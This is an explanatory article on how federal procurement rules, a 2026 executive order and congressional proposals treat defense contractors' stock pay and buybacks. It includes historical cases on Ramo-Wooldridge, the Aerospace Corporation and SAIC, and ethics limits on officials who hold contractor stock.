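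Stock pay could help Anduril hire without helping defense as a whole, because some of the people it attracts already work in the field. Three of Anduril's five founders had worked at Palantir, and the company advertises on a job board for people with security clearances, with the same promise of stock. An engineer who moves there from Lockheed may do more useful work, but Lockheed has to replace her, whereas an engineer from Google adds to the defense workforce. No one can tell how many employees came from outside defense unless Anduril publishes where they worked before.

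## What the government will reimburse: federal rules on stock and high salaries

Lockheed may give few engineers stock partly because it does much of its work under cost-type contracts, where it bills the government for its engineers' pay. A company can still pay someone $2 million or grant her options, but auditors can keep the cost off that bill, leaving the company's shareholders to bear it.

### How pay becomes a bill

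An engineer on a cost-type contract records her hours against that contract. The company multiplies the hours by her hourly pay, then adds a share of costs that belong to no single contract, such as health insurance, rent and the finance department. It usually charges these indirect costs as a percentage of direct pay. Before billing, its accountants must remove any costs that are unallowable under federal rules.

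Suppose an engineer earns $250,000 and spends the whole year on one contract, at a company whose indirect costs equal half of its direct pay. The company charges the contract $375,000 for her work. It also earns a fee, which the company and the government usually fix in dollars when they sign. A fee of 8 percent of the estimated cost would be $30,000, for a total of $405,000. If the work costs more than planned, the government reimburses the extra cost but the fee stays at $30,000. Federal law limits a fixed fee to 15 percent of the estimated cost for research and development and 10 percent for most other work.

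The company bills at estimated percentages during the year and reports its actual costs afterward. The Defense Contract Audit Agency can audit those costs, sometimes years later, and one side pays the other the difference. If the company's final claim for indirect costs includes something the rules expressly exclude, the company can owe a penalty equal to that amount, plus interest. Stock pay often falls under indirect costs, so a mistake about it can affect all of the company's cost-type contracts.

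### Which stock awards a contractor can charge

The detailed limits are in section 31.205-6, *Compensation for personal services*, of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchases. Pay has to be reasonable for the work and follow an established plan. A contracting officer can compare it with pay at firms of the same size, in the same industry and area. The treatment of stock also depends on its form.

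| Form of pay | What the contractor can charge |
| --- | --- |
| RSUs for a fixed number of shares | The shares' value on the day the number became known |
| Stock options, stock appreciation rights and "phantom" stock | Nothing |
| Cash paid in place of an option | Nothing |
| Dividends on employees' shares | Nothing |
| Special awards for staying on after a takeover | Nothing |
| Stock placed in an employee stock ownership plan, a trust that holds shares for staff | The shares' value on the day the trust received them, within tax limits |

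If the hypothetical Anduril engineer with 2,400 RSUs worked on a cost-type contract, Anduril could seek to charge the government about $41,000 for each of the four vesting years, based on the May 2026 price of $69 a share. Later changes in the share price, such as the rise to $94.80 in October, would not raise or lower that charge. The charge could be lower from the start, because an appraiser might value her common stock below the $69 that investors paid. Anduril would also have to allow for employees who leave before their RSUs vest.

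The rules are much stricter for options. A contractor cannot charge the government for any pay "calculated, or valued, based on changes in the price of corporate securities." Luna, a technology contractor, tried to charge for options at their estimated value on the day of the grant. It used the Black-Scholes formula, which relies partly on how much the share price fluctuates. The government objected that this made the estimate a value based on price changes. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals agreed, according to Aprio, an accounting firm.

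The result seems too strict if the aim is only to keep taxpayers from paying for windfalls. Luna's estimate was fixed on the day of the grant, so a later jump in the share price would not have raised the government's bill. But an estimate for a private company's options depends heavily on assumptions the company chooses, which auditors would have had to check.

Companies that let employees choose between cash and options may not be reimbursed for the cash. SpaceX lets some staff take cash instead of options, and Palantir once offered higher salaries to recruits who accepted fewer options. An auditor who read the rule literally could refuse to reimburse the extra cash because it replaced unallowable compensation. The company could respond that the cash was ordinary salary at a market rate, and it would have a stronger case if it set salaries first and granted stock separately.

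The bar on option costs comes from the regulation, so officials could change it without Congress. The government began rewriting the whole regulation in 2025, but the bar was still in the official online text in mid-2026. The Pentagon has since asked companies about simplifying its accounting requirements. *Pentagon Seeks Industry Feedback on Contract Accounting Reforms* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the department wants its audit rules to fit better with generally accepted accounting principles, the standards companies use for their public accounts. Under those standards, a company records an expense for options when it grants them. But the department's July 31 letter concerns data and audit requirements, and aligning those with the standards would not by itself make options chargeable.

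### The cap on pay per employee

Even when pay passes these tests, the government reimburses only up to a yearly limit for each person. The older limit applied to an employee's total annual pay, according to the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Determination of Benchmark Compensation Amount for Certain Executives and Employees* (2013). Officials based it on what large listed companies paid their top executives, so it rose when those executives got raises. It reached about $981,000 for 2013 and $1.14 million for 2014.

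Congress replaced that formula in the Bipartisan Budget Act of December 2013, which set the cap at $487,000 for contracts awarded on or after June 24, 2014, and tied later increases to the Employment Cost Index, a government measure of what American employers spend on wages and benefits. The cap originally applied only to senior executives. In 2011 Congress extended it to all employees on new contracts with the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard, and the 2013 law extended it to all employees on contracts with every executive agency.

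| Year in which the contractor incurs the cost | Cap per employee |
| --- | --- |
| Second half of 2014, and 2015 | $487,000 |
| 2016 | $500,000 |
| 2018 | $525,000 |
| 2020 | $555,000 |
| 2022 | $589,000 |
| 2023 | $619,000 |
| 2024 | $646,000 |
| 2025 | $671,000 |

These figures come from the White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024). A 3.5 percent rise in the index would put the 2026 cap at about $694,000. The cap covers salary, bonuses, deferred pay and the company's contributions to retirement accounts such as 401(k)s. RSUs would normally count as deferred pay or a bonus, so a researcher who receives $500,000 in salary and $400,000 in RSUs a year would exceed the 2025 cap by $229,000.

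Pay below the cap must still be reasonable and properly belong to the contract, according to the White House's *Contractor Employee Compensation Cap Overview*. Redstone GCI's *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year CY 2026* adds that auditors look at the employee's role, experience and work, and often question bonuses and long-term incentives.

Under 10 U.S.C. 3744 and 41 U.S.C. 4304, the head of an agency may make "narrowly targeted" exceptions to the cap for scientists, engineers and other specialists if the agency needs the exceptions to keep access to their skills. For each person in an excepted job, the agency must consider the person's duties and how much taxpayers would pay them. The White House budget office must tell Congress about any waivers in effect.

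A leading AI researcher would be an obvious candidate for the exception, but there is no well-known case of an agency using it. The White House document that lists the caps explains how to grant an exception but doesn't name any agency that has granted one. Agencies may rarely need to, because a contractor can pay a specialist above the cap out of its profits. An exception also wouldn't make an engineer's stock options reimbursable, because it raises the cap but doesn't lift the separate bar on option costs.

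### Billing an engineer and a researcher

In this example, two people each spent all of 2025 on one contract. The first is the engineer with a $250,000 salary, whose options later gained $400,000. The second is an AI researcher who earned $1.5 million in cash. For simplicity, the figures leave out indirect costs and the fee.

Under a cost-type contract, the company can bill the engineer's whole salary, if it is reasonable, but none of her option gain. If her options let her buy 10,000 shares at $10 each when they are worth $50, the company issues $500,000 of stock for $100,000. The company spends no cash on the $400,000 difference, but every other shareholder ends up owning slightly less of the business. The company also owes payroll tax on her gain, and it probably can't bill that tax either, because it arises only from an unallowable cost.

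The researcher's pay is a much bigger problem for a cost-type contractor. The company could bill at most $671,000 of it and would have to cover the other $829,000 some other way. At a fee of 8 percent, that would take the entire fee on more than $10 million of work. If she spent only half her time on the contract, the company could bill half of the capped amount, or $335,500.

| Agreement | Engineer: $250,000 salary, $400,000 option gain | Researcher: $1.5 million in cash |
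| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost-type contract | The government pays $250,000, and shareholders bear the option gain | The government pays up to $671,000, and the company finds $829,000 |
| Fixed-price contract negotiated from cost estimates | The estimate can include her salary but not her options | The estimate can include up to the cap |
| Commercial purchase | The agency pays the product's price, whatever she earns | The same |
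| Other transaction with a fixed payment for each milestone | The agency pays the agreed amount, whatever she earns | The same |
| Other transaction that reimburses costs | The two sides negotiate which costs count | The same |

When an agency negotiates a fixed-price contract by analyzing a company's estimated costs, it applies the same limits to the estimate. But the two sides only have to agree on the total price, and the company keeps any savings. If it expected to spend $10 million on a $12 million contract and finishes for $9 million, it can spend the extra million on the researcher. SpaceX can do this with savings on its launches.

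Commercial purchases, such as those of Palantir's software, usually involve no such cost analysis. An "other transaction" is an agreement that Congress lets the Pentagon use for research and prototypes outside ordinary procurement law. The pay limits don't automatically apply to these agreements, but an agency that reimburses costs can add the limits to the terms.

### Windfalls and scarce researchers

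The government has good reason to refuse to reimburse option gains. The engineer's $400,000 may have come from falling interest rates or a successful product that had nothing to do with the contract. An agency can't budget for this cost, and a contractor would have little reason to control it if taxpayers paid for every rise in its share price. Investors get most of the benefit when a company grows, so it is reasonable for them to pay for the stock that helped it hire.

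The cap is easier to criticize. Agencies tend to use cost-type contracts when nobody can predict what the work will cost, as in early research. A company with one of these contracts has a strong reason to assign someone who costs $600,000 and keep the $1.5 million researcher on a commercial product. The agency may get less experienced people on its hardest projects. A nonprofit contractor has even more trouble paying above the cap, since it has no stock to offer and only a small fee to cover the excess.

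The cap would not affect most cleared engineers, since the advertised salaries at Palantir and Anduril were all below $300,000, less than half the cap. Companies can also switch from options to RSUs, which they can charge at their value on the grant date. The argument that the rules drive away talent is plausible mainly for the few AI researchers with very high cash pay, and agency heads can already make exceptions for them.

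Taxpayers can fund windfalls even when these rules don't apply. If an agency pays $20 million for software that it could have bought for $15 million, the extra profit raises the value of employees' stock, and no auditor will question their pay. Taxpayers' only protection is for the agency to negotiate a good price, which is hard when only one company makes the product. Mayer Brown's *Senate NDAA Would Impose Sweeping New Restrictions on Stock Buybacks and Dividends* (2026) notes that the administration has made fixed-price contracts the default, so this problem is growing.

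### The January 2026 executive order

President Trump's January 7, 2026 executive order, *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting*, goes beyond reimbursement to restrict what contractors do with their own money. Trump accused large contractors of buying back stock and paying dividends while they fell behind on weapons. The order forbids both, "effective immediately," until the companies can deliver a superior product on time and on budget.

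The sections with instructions for officials are narrower. They gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 30 days to identify contractors that had bought back stock or paid out money while underperforming, investing too little or producing too slowly. He notifies each company and can give it 15 days to propose a board-approved remedy. If they can't agree, he may use the remedies in the contract or the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct some industrial production.

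The Secretary also had 60 days to start adding new terms to future contracts. One bars buybacks and distributions during a period of poor performance. Another requires companies to tie executives' incentive pay to delivery and production instead of short-term measures such as free cash flow. A third lets him freeze executives' base salaries, except for inflation adjustments, at a company he finds is underperforming. None of these terms limits the stock that ordinary engineers receive. Even some executive stock awards could satisfy the order, such as the SpaceX chief financial officer's options that vest as launch costs fall.

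The order's reach is unclear. JD Supra's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Limiting Stock Buybacks and Dividends* notes that the order does not define "large," "major" or "contractor," so as written it covers every company that contracts with the department. The review is limited to makers of critical weapons, supplies and equipment, but the new contract terms apply to "any new or existing defense contractor," which includes startups. The law firm Reed Smith expected officials to spend the first months working out policy before enforcing anything. Little is public about how the department has applied the order since, and the Secretary does not have to publish the names of the companies he notifies.

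A company's purchases of its employees' shares could fall under the order, because it does not define "stock buy-back" either. SpaceX bought back its own stock in the ordinary sense when it spent $522 million in 2025 on shares from current and former employees. The Secretary could object if a private contractor he considered too slow did the same. The company could reply that Trump's complaint was about enriching investors, and that its purchases gave staff a way to collect their pay. The drafters also seem to have had listed companies in mind, because the order asks the SEC to reconsider its protections for buybacks under Rule 10b-18, which mostly concerns purchases on the open market.

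Whether the order applies depends on who buys the shares. When Anduril arranged for existing investors to buy employees' shares, the investors supplied the money, so the company made no buyback. Musk's purchases through his trust were outside the order's terms for the same reason. A contractor that feared a finding of underperformance could therefore continue its tender offers by bringing in outside buyers, though it would have to find enough of them and report any large foreign ones.

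### Proposals in Congress

In March 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley proposed a law that would limit engineers' stock gains directly. The U.S. Senate's *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting Act of 2026* (2026) would cap what any employee of a large Pentagon contractor could receive at $5 million a year. The total would include equity pay and "any profits realized from the buying or selling of securities." A contractor would count as large if it received more than $250 million from the Defense Department in any of the previous three years. Palantir, SpaceX and Anduril would probably all qualify.

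A SpaceX engineer who earned $200,000 and sold $10 million of old stock in one year could put her employer in breach of its contract. She could avoid this by spreading the sales over several years, though the price might fall in the meantime. The company would have to certify every year that, to the best of its knowledge, no employee had exceeded the limit, so it might need to monitor its employees' brokerage accounts. The Secretary could exempt contractors that met delivery and performance targets at least 80 percent of the time.

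The Senate Armed Services Committee put part of the idea into its version of the annual defense authorization bill in June. Mayer Brown's account of the provision, Section 815, describes limits on buybacks and dividends but no cap on pay. From June 15, 2027, every company that contracts directly with the Pentagon would have to promise not to buy back exchange-listed stock or make "other capital distributions" unless the Secretary approved its plan for defense investments. This requirement would apply regardless of the company's performance or the size of its contract.

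Representative Chris Deluzio, who offered a similar amendment in the House, said in *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026) that contractors had cut their investment in research and equipment while spending more on buybacks and dividends. Neil Bradley of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce replied that companies with only a little defense business would give it up rather than let the government control their finances. *Senate Panel Advances NDAA Measure Restricting Defense Contractor Stock Buybacks* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Aerospace Industries Association also warned that the limits would deter new entrants. Both groups represent companies that want to keep buying back stock, but the warning is credible for a large technology company with a $3 million Pentagon contract and a $50 billion buyback program.

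Deluzio's amendment failed, and the House passed its bill 216 to 212 without limits on buybacks. In *NDAA Buyback Fight Moves to the Senate*, the CHRO Association expected the two chambers to settle on a final text in November or December.

As drafted, Section 815 would affect employees of listed and private companies differently. SpaceX and Palantir could no longer buy back their listed stock without a waiver, but their engineers could still sell on the stock exchange. Anduril's shares are not listed, so the buyback ban would not cover them, but a lawyer could argue that a company buying shares from its shareholders is making a "capital distribution," since corporate law often treats it as one. If the Pentagon accepted that argument, Anduril's employees could sell in a tender only if outside investors bought the shares or the Secretary granted a waiver.

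## Two older cases: Ramo-Wooldridge and SAIC

Two contractors founded long before Palantir did secret work while their own people held valuable private stock. The Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation, founded in 1953, directed the engineering of the Air Force's nuclear missiles. Congress and rival companies objected to its role, and in 1960 the Air Force moved much of the company's work to a nonprofit. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), founded in 1969, did research for defense and intelligence agencies and belonged mostly to its employees. It chose to end its employee ownership after 37 years.

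### Directing the missile program

Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge ran missile and electronics work at Hughes Aircraft until September 1953, when they resigned to start their own company. Thompson Products, a manufacturer of car and aircraft valves, financed it. *The Legacy of TRW and Space Park* (Hromas, 2008) reports that Thompson controlled 49 percent of the stock and the founders 51 percent. The founders paid little for their shares and contributed mainly their reputations and their ability to recruit other scientists.

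The Air Force badly needed such people. In February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann, on which both founders sat, advised it to create a new organization to direct development of an intercontinental missile. The U.S. Air Force's *Report of the Secretary of the Air Force Management Study Committee* (1960) says that in July von Neumann's scientific advisers concluded that no aircraft company had the technical depth to run the program. It also says that a Pentagon official told the Air Force that Ramo-Wooldridge could either be a small advisory staff or take charge of the engineering, with as many people as that required.

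The Air Force chose the larger role. Stenbit (2008), in *Memorial Tributes*, dates the company's selection to within a week of its founding, but formal approval came almost a year later, on September 8, 1954.

The Air Force signed a separate contract for each major part of the missile, instead of following the usual method of having one aircraft manufacturer design it and hire the other companies as subcontractors. For the Atlas missile, Convair built the airframe, a division of North American Aviation built the engines, and General Electric built the nose cone. Ramo-Wooldridge worked out how the parts had to fit together, reviewed each company's progress and told the companies what to change, a job the Air Force called "systems engineering and technical direction." The Air Force kept control of the contracts and the final decisions.

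Bernard Schriever, the general in charge of the program, explained the choice in August 1954. Aircraft companies already had plenty of work, and his advisers doubted that these companies could attract the best scientists, whom Ramo-Wooldridge was successfully recruiting. Ramo-Wooldridge also had no missile factory to keep busy, so Schriever expected its advice to be objective. The company could not develop or produce the missile or any of its components, so that its advice would stay objective.

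Despite the ban on hardware, Ramo-Wooldridge grew very fast, as the staff numbers in Hromas show.

| Year | All staff | Staff on ballistic missiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1953 | 18 | None listed |
| 1954 | 281 | 170 |
| 1955 | 1,156 | 760 |
| 1956 | 2,657 | 1,557 |
| 1957 | 3,269 | 1,961 |

The program was growing too. GAO's *Findings Resulting from Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960) called it the largest single military program the United States had ever undertaken. By May 1960 the Air Force had committed about $7 billion to it and was spending about $2 billion a year. Ramo-Wooldridge or its successor gave technical direction on every missile in GAO's review except the Jupiter, which the Army had developed.

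### Why competitors objected

An adviser in this position has to see almost everything. It can't judge whether an engine will suit an airframe without the designs, the test results and an honest account of what has gone wrong. Jensen explains in *The Nonprofit Aerospace Corporation as Third Party Systems Architect-Engineer* that this alarmed the companies involved because much of their know-how had no patent protection, so it was valuable only as long as competitors didn't have it. Some companies withheld such information even from the government, for fear that officials would use it to seek bids from rivals.

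Suppose two companies offered guidance systems for a missile. Ramo-Wooldridge would study both designs and advise the Air Force on which to buy. It was barred from selling a guidance system for that missile, but it had other divisions that developed computers, communications equipment and controls. The ban did not stop those divisions from selling a computer for an aircraft, and the losing bidder could reasonably wonder whether Ramo-Wooldridge had used its ideas in that computer.

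Companies also resented the loss of power. Time's *Missiles Away* reported that the Air Force had taken the prime contract from Convair and given it to a young electronics firm. Convair still had a large job on the Atlas but no longer directed the other companies. Air & Space Forces Magazine said that Ramo-Wooldridge and the Air Force's missile division took over many of the manufacturers' traditional prerogatives.

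Manufacturers wanted that authority back, so their complaints were partly self-interested. But the Air Force had already faced the same conflict of interest with less money at stake. After the Second World War it hired Douglas Aircraft to run Project RAND, a group of civilian scientists who advised on future warfare. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *High Tech Trailblazers*, the arrangement raised concern that an aircraft maker was advising a customer for aircraft. In 1948, with Douglas's consent, the Air Force moved the project and its staff to a new nonprofit, the RAND Corporation.

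### The merger that formed TRW

In 1957 Ramo-Wooldridge reorganized its missile division as Space Technology Laboratories (STL). In October 1958 Ramo-Wooldridge merged with Thompson Products to form Thompson Ramo Wooldridge, later renamed TRW. The founders' stock in a private company became stock in a large listed manufacturer, so they could sell it without finding a private buyer.

The merger made the conflict worse because the adviser, in which Thompson had been an investor, now belonged to a company that made aircraft parts and wanted more military business. TRW kept STL as a separate subsidiary and made General Jimmy Doolittle, the famous wartime pilot, chairman of its board. It also moved the other Ramo-Wooldridge divisions to a new site, partly to keep them apart from STL.

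These precautions resemble the remedies for foreign ownership, which limit an owner's control but let it keep the profits. Such remedies work when the danger is that the owner will steal secrets or interfere with the work. They work less well for an adviser like STL, whose staff knew that TRW owned the company and could see which decisions would benefit TRW, so they could help it without being told to.

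STL had also started to build spacecraft. NASA launched STL's Pioneer 1 in October 1958 and Explorer 6 in August 1959. Neither was a missile, so the 1954 ban did not obviously apply. But the companies STL supervised also hoped to build spacecraft.

### The 1959 inquiries

A House subcommittee under Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, held hearings on missile management in 1959. The resulting House Committee on Government Operations report, *Organization and Management of Missile Programs* (1959), recommended converting STL into a nonprofit like RAND.

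In September of that year the Secretary of the Air Force also asked a committee of outside experts to review the arrangement. Clark Millikan, a Caltech professor, chaired it, and its members included the aviator Charles Lindbergh. Some members had a stake in the answer. One worked for Hughes, the company Ramo and Wooldridge had left, and another for Bell Telephone Laboratories, which was developing guidance for the Titan missile under STL's technical direction.

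Millikan's committee was nevertheless convinced that the arrangement with STL had "worked extremely well," both in the quality of the missiles and in the speed of the work. It objected that STL had grown far beyond the original plan and that the Air Force kept giving it extra tasks because it was available and competent. Many people in industry feared that STL would become an Air Force "arsenal" that developed and produced weapons itself. The committee thought this could restrict competition between technical ideas and leave the Air Force with fewer of them.

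The committee recommended dividing STL's work. The Air Force would still need a permanent outside adviser to plan ahead, sketch new systems, evaluate companies' proposals and monitor their progress. That adviser had to be "basically non-competitive" in experimental systems as well as production hardware, so it could not have built spacecraft like Pioneer. Ordinary competing companies would eventually take over the detailed direction of particular projects.

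The committee also considered who might own the adviser, in background notes that not every member endorsed. The table lists the arrangements the Air Force used or considered between 1954 and 1960, with the weakness of each.

| Arrangement | What happened | Remaining conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private company barred from missile hardware | Used from 1954 | It could apply what it learned to other products |
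| Separate subsidiary of TRW | Used from 1958 | Its owner also sold military equipment |
| Sale of TRW's STL stock to the public | The Air Force found it "entirely unacceptable" | Shareholders would still profit from the adviser's growth |
| New for-profit company with no TRW ownership | Considered | It would still earn more from larger assignments |
| Nonprofit corporation | Adopted in 1960 | It could still seek to grow, and its staff could own stock in other contractors |

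GAO, the congressional audit agency, suggested that the Air Force develop its own capability to do this work. Millikan's committee also wanted a stronger in-house staff, but thought the best technical people would have to work outside the civil service for the time being.

### The Aerospace Corporation

The Air Force chose the nonprofit. The Aerospace Corporation began in June 1960, and about 1,700 of STL's 3,680 employees transferred to it. Aerospace could not pay dividends or unreasonable salaries, and it would risk its tax exemption by taking commercial business. An executive named Rechtin later described the advantage as "We have no stockholders" in the Los Angeles Times' *Aerospace Corp.: Profile Low, Power Great*.

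Jensen, Aerospace's general counsel, had reason to present its solution favorably, but he acknowledged that nonprofit status did not remove every conflict of interest. Employees could still have financial interests in the companies they supervised. Those in sensitive positions had to disclose outside interests to top management periodically, and Aerospace could write this rule into their employment contracts. Aerospace could pay an engineer well, but as a nonprofit it could not offer her stock, and she might have to explain any stock she held in Convair.

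The move was not meant to make the staff poorer. In its notes, the committee advised the new organization to consider STL's pay rates, which had been set high enough to attract good people, and to credit past service in its pension plan. It also suggested a bonus or deferred pay for executives, as long as this did not endanger the tax exemption. One member worried that important people would be reluctant to commit their careers to an organization limited to advising, and warned against forcing them to choose too quickly.

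Forty-six percent of STL's staff moved, which is some evidence that an adviser can recruit without stock. But many of them were following their projects to the new employer, and there is no count of how many would have stayed with STL if they had been free to choose. An organization that starts with 1,700 experienced people also has a much easier task than one that must hire from scratch.

TRW also benefited from the split. Once STL was no longer the Air Force's general adviser, it could bid for satellites, and it later built the Vela satellites, used to detect nuclear explosions, and the first missile-warning satellites of the Defense Support Program. Ramo told the Los Angeles Times that he had originally suggested creating Aerospace to free his company from an unavoidable conflict. He may have done so, but Congress and an Air Force committee were already pressing for a change by then.

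The separation was also incomplete. Millikan's committee had warned that work on the Titan and Minuteman missiles could not safely move to another organization for some time, and STL kept its engineering role on Minuteman. TRW therefore built satellites while advising on missiles. The Air Force accepted a conflict of interest on projects already under way when ending it would have caused too much delay.

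### Whether the founders' wealth was the problem

Litton Industries, also started by people from Hughes, helps to separate the founders' wealth from their role. Charles "Tex" Thornton left Hughes in the same wave of resignations as Ramo and Wooldridge and built Litton, which made military electronics and desk calculators. Time's *Electronics Man with a Plan* reported that each $29,200 package of securities bought by Litton's first investors had grown almost 18-fold, to $522,760. Time's *The Yankee Tinkerers* put the value of Thornton's own stock at $37 million by about 1960.

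Litton's founder made a fortune in a business that depended partly on the military, and nobody set up a nonprofit to take over his work. Litton sold equipment but did not evaluate its competitors' proposals for the Air Force or have a right to see their designs. This is only one company, and it had civilian customers too, but its treatment is hard to explain if the government objected to wealth from defense stock in general.

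The settlement with TRW also suggests that the problem was the company's role as adviser. Ramo and Wooldridge kept their TRW stock, and TRW kept STL. The Air Force changed who advised it but left the founders' gains alone. Millikan's committee was willing to consider a profit-making adviser, as long as TRW did not own it. It even thought a for-profit company might be easier to keep small, because the Air Force would negotiate a fee for each project, whereas limiting a nonprofit's size would require constant vigilance.

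But ownership mattered too. The Air Force gave the same advisory role to Aerospace, which was staffed largely by the same people and also saw companies' secrets and evaluated their work. Aerospace, however, had no owner who could gain from the results. The objection was therefore that a company was advising the government on what to buy while its owners could profit from the advice. The founders' gains probably made the arrangement easier to attack, but it would not have ended if they had made similar gains by selling equipment.

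### SAIC's internal stock market

The physicist J. Robert Beyster founded SAIC in 1969 with a small group of scientists in La Jolla, California (UC San Diego Library's *J. Robert Beyster Collection* holds his papers). By 2006 SAIC had more than 40,000 employees, many with clearances, and annual revenue of nearly $8 billion. Beyster wanted the people who did the work to own the company, although venture capitalists would normally expect to own much of a company like this.

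SAIC had about 17,500 shareholders in December 1994, according to a pie chart the company sent to the Federal Election Commission.

| Owner | Share of SAIC's stock |
| --- | --- |
| Employee retirement plans | 47% |
| Employees | 37% |
| Outsiders | 9% |
| Directors and elected officers | 6% |
| Consultants | 1% |

SAIC did not list its stock because it wanted to remain employee-owned, so its employees needed another way to sell their shares. Frank (1994), a company lawyer, described the solution in an overview for the same commission. In 1973 SAIC set up Bull, Inc., a wholly owned broker-dealer, to run what it called the "limited market." On four dates a year, existing shareholders could sell and company-approved buyers could buy. SpaceX later offered its staff sales about twice a year, and Anduril has offered them less often.

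Everyone traded at one price, which the board set. Its formula combined SAIC's equity (assets minus debts) with the company's profits over the previous four quarters. The board multiplied the profits by a "market factor," a number it chose to reflect stock market conditions. Suppose $10 of a $40 share price came from equity and $30 from profits. If the board raised the market factor by 10 percent, the price would rise to $43, even though SAIC's business had not changed.

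By 2006 an outside appraisal firm was helping SAIC's board set the share price, according to the company's prospectus (SAIC 2006). On June 1 of that year a share cost $48.06, so an employee selling 1,000 shares would receive $48,060 if there were enough buyers. If there weren't, SAIC could buy the remaining shares but did not have to. If buyers wanted only 60 percent of the shares on offer and SAIC bought none, she would receive about $28,800 and keep 400 shares until the next trade date.

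SAIC also had the right to buy back departing employees' shares, so the stock would return to current employees. It evidently did not always use that right. In 1994 outside owners, most of them former employees and their families, held 9 percent of the company.

This control over buyers was useful to SAIC as a company with clearances. Because it knew its shareholders and could refuse a buyer, it had much less reason to worry about unknown foreign investors than SpaceX or Anduril did in private markets. The drawback was that employees had only one official place to sell their shares, which SAIC ran.

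### Disputes over price and cash

The people who set a formula price also have a stake in it, which is its main weakness. A higher price raised the value of the 6 percent of SAIC's stock that directors and officers owned, while a lower one reduced what the company paid to buy back shares from departing employees. Employees' interests also conflicted, since those buying their first shares would want a low price and those about to retire would want a high one. The appraisers gave employees some protection, but they could not replace buyers who were free to offer more.

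The share price mattered even more because retirement plans held almost half of the stock, so many employees depended on SAIC for both their salary and their retirement savings. In a letter to the election commission, SAIC (1995) explained that employees could borrow up to half of their vested balance. They could also exchange certain SAIC shares in their accounts for mutual funds, but only as many as the internal market could absorb. An employee worried about the company therefore couldn't be sure of selling quickly.

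The formula also mattered to taxpayers. Current rules let contractors bill the government for stock they put into an employee ownership trust. A generous valuation of unlisted stock could therefore raise the bill, so auditors have reason to check the valuation.

The system also needed cash. In its early years SAIC was hiring quickly, and new employees bought shares from the few who left. A company whose founding generation is retiring has more sellers. If shareholders had wanted to sell five million more shares in a year than employees wanted to buy, SAIC would have needed about $240 million at the June 2006 price to buy the excess. It could not have spent that money on acquisitions or research. If it had refused to buy, employees would have learned that their stock was harder to sell than they had thought, and more of them might have tried to sell.

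A stock exchange listing passed this burden to outside investors and gave SAIC shares that it could use to buy other companies. In 2005 the company planned to form a new parent and then list it. Under the terms in its proxy statement, each ordinary Class A share of the old SAIC would become two preferred shares of the new parent. Defense Industry Daily noted the reversal, because SAIC still credited its success largely to employee ownership.

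The listing in October 2006 provided a rare test of the formula. SAIC sold new shares to the public at $15 and paid its existing owners a special dividend of $15 on each old share. Someone with one old share ended up with $15 in cash and two new shares worth $15 each at the offering price, or $45 altogether. That was about 6 percent less than the June price of $48.06. So, at least by the end, the board had not been cheating sellers by setting the price far too low. The listing provides little evidence about the previous three decades, when no outside investor was setting a price.

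Beyster, who had stepped down as leader before SAIC went public, thought the listing was a serious mistake. In *The SAIC Solution* he wrote that the board had abandoned the ownership culture, with a "terribly negative impact" on the company, its people and its results. He knew SAIC better than any outside critic, but he was also defending his life's work. The company had a new chief executive and was far larger than in its early decades, and either change could have weakened the culture without a listing. Employees who had waited years to sell may have valued a daily market more than Beyster did.

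### Why SAIC's arrangement lasted

SAIC's wide ownership reduced one of the incentives that had caused trouble for Ramo-Wooldridge. If biased advice had earned SAIC an extra $10 million, and its 17,500 shareholders had owned equal stakes, each would have gained about $570, too little to justify an ordinary engineer risking her clearance and career. Ramo-Wooldridge's two founders would have had a claim on $5.1 million of the same profit.

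Her managers had stronger incentives because they owned more stock and a new contract could bring them promotions and bonuses. An employee-owned company can therefore have the same conflict of interest as any other company. SAIC's structure survived mainly because the company had many contracts with many agencies rather than one dominant advisory post. No group of manufacturers had to take its instructions on the country's largest weapons program.

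Federal procurement rules came to address such conflicts one contract at a time, and their standard restriction closely follows the 1954 ban on hardware. A contractor that provides systems engineering and technical direction for a weapon, without overall responsibility for building it, may not supply the weapon or its major components. The company can still sell other products to the same agency, and the restriction doesn't limit how much of its stock its engineers can own.

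The government once sued SAIC over this kind of conflict. In the 1990s, SAIC advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling slightly radioactive material and promised to avoid business that could bias its advice. The government alleged that SAIC had relationships with companies that stood to profit from recycling. A jury found against SAIC in 2008. In 2010 an appeals court threw out the fraud judgment because the jury had received faulty instructions, but upheld the finding that SAIC had broken its contract. The government objected to SAIC's other business relationships and did not ask the employees who gave the advice to sell their stock.

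## When people on the government's side hold contractor stock

SAIC's scientists could own company stock while advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But if one of them had taken a job at the commission, kept her shares and recommended SAIC for another contract, she would have risked prison.

Everyone knows that a contractor's engineer wants the government to buy her company's product. The agency relies on its own officials to test her claims, compare rival bids and negotiate the price. If one of those officials also owns the company's stock, a higher price makes both the official and the engineer richer at taxpayers' expense. Federal ethics law therefore restricts the official's stockholdings but not the engineer's.

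### What the statutes forbid

The main rule is section 208 of Title 18, a criminal law that Congress passed in 1962. According to OpenJurist's *18 USC 208*, an official may not take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. Giving advice or making a recommendation counts as taking part, even if someone else makes the decision. The financial interests of her spouse and minor children count as hers, as do those of any organization that employs her or with which she is negotiating a job. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years if she broke the law willfully.

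According to an Office of Government Ethics guide, an official must stay out of any matter with a direct and predictable effect on the finances of a company whose stock she owns. This applies even if the matter is too small to move the share price. An Army official with Anduril stock could not approve a $3 million order from the company, even though Anduril is worth $90 billion.

However, the law covers only a "particular matter," such as a contract, a lawsuit or a rule for one industry, and not broad policy. The same official could probably help decide that the Army should rely more on unmanned weapons, even though that might raise Anduril's stock price more than any single order would.

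Regulations let an official work on most contract decisions while owning up to $15,000 of stock in the affected companies, but only if the stock is publicly traded. She could therefore work on a Palantir contract while owning $14,000 of Palantir stock, but not on an Anduril contract while owning $5,000 of Anduril stock.

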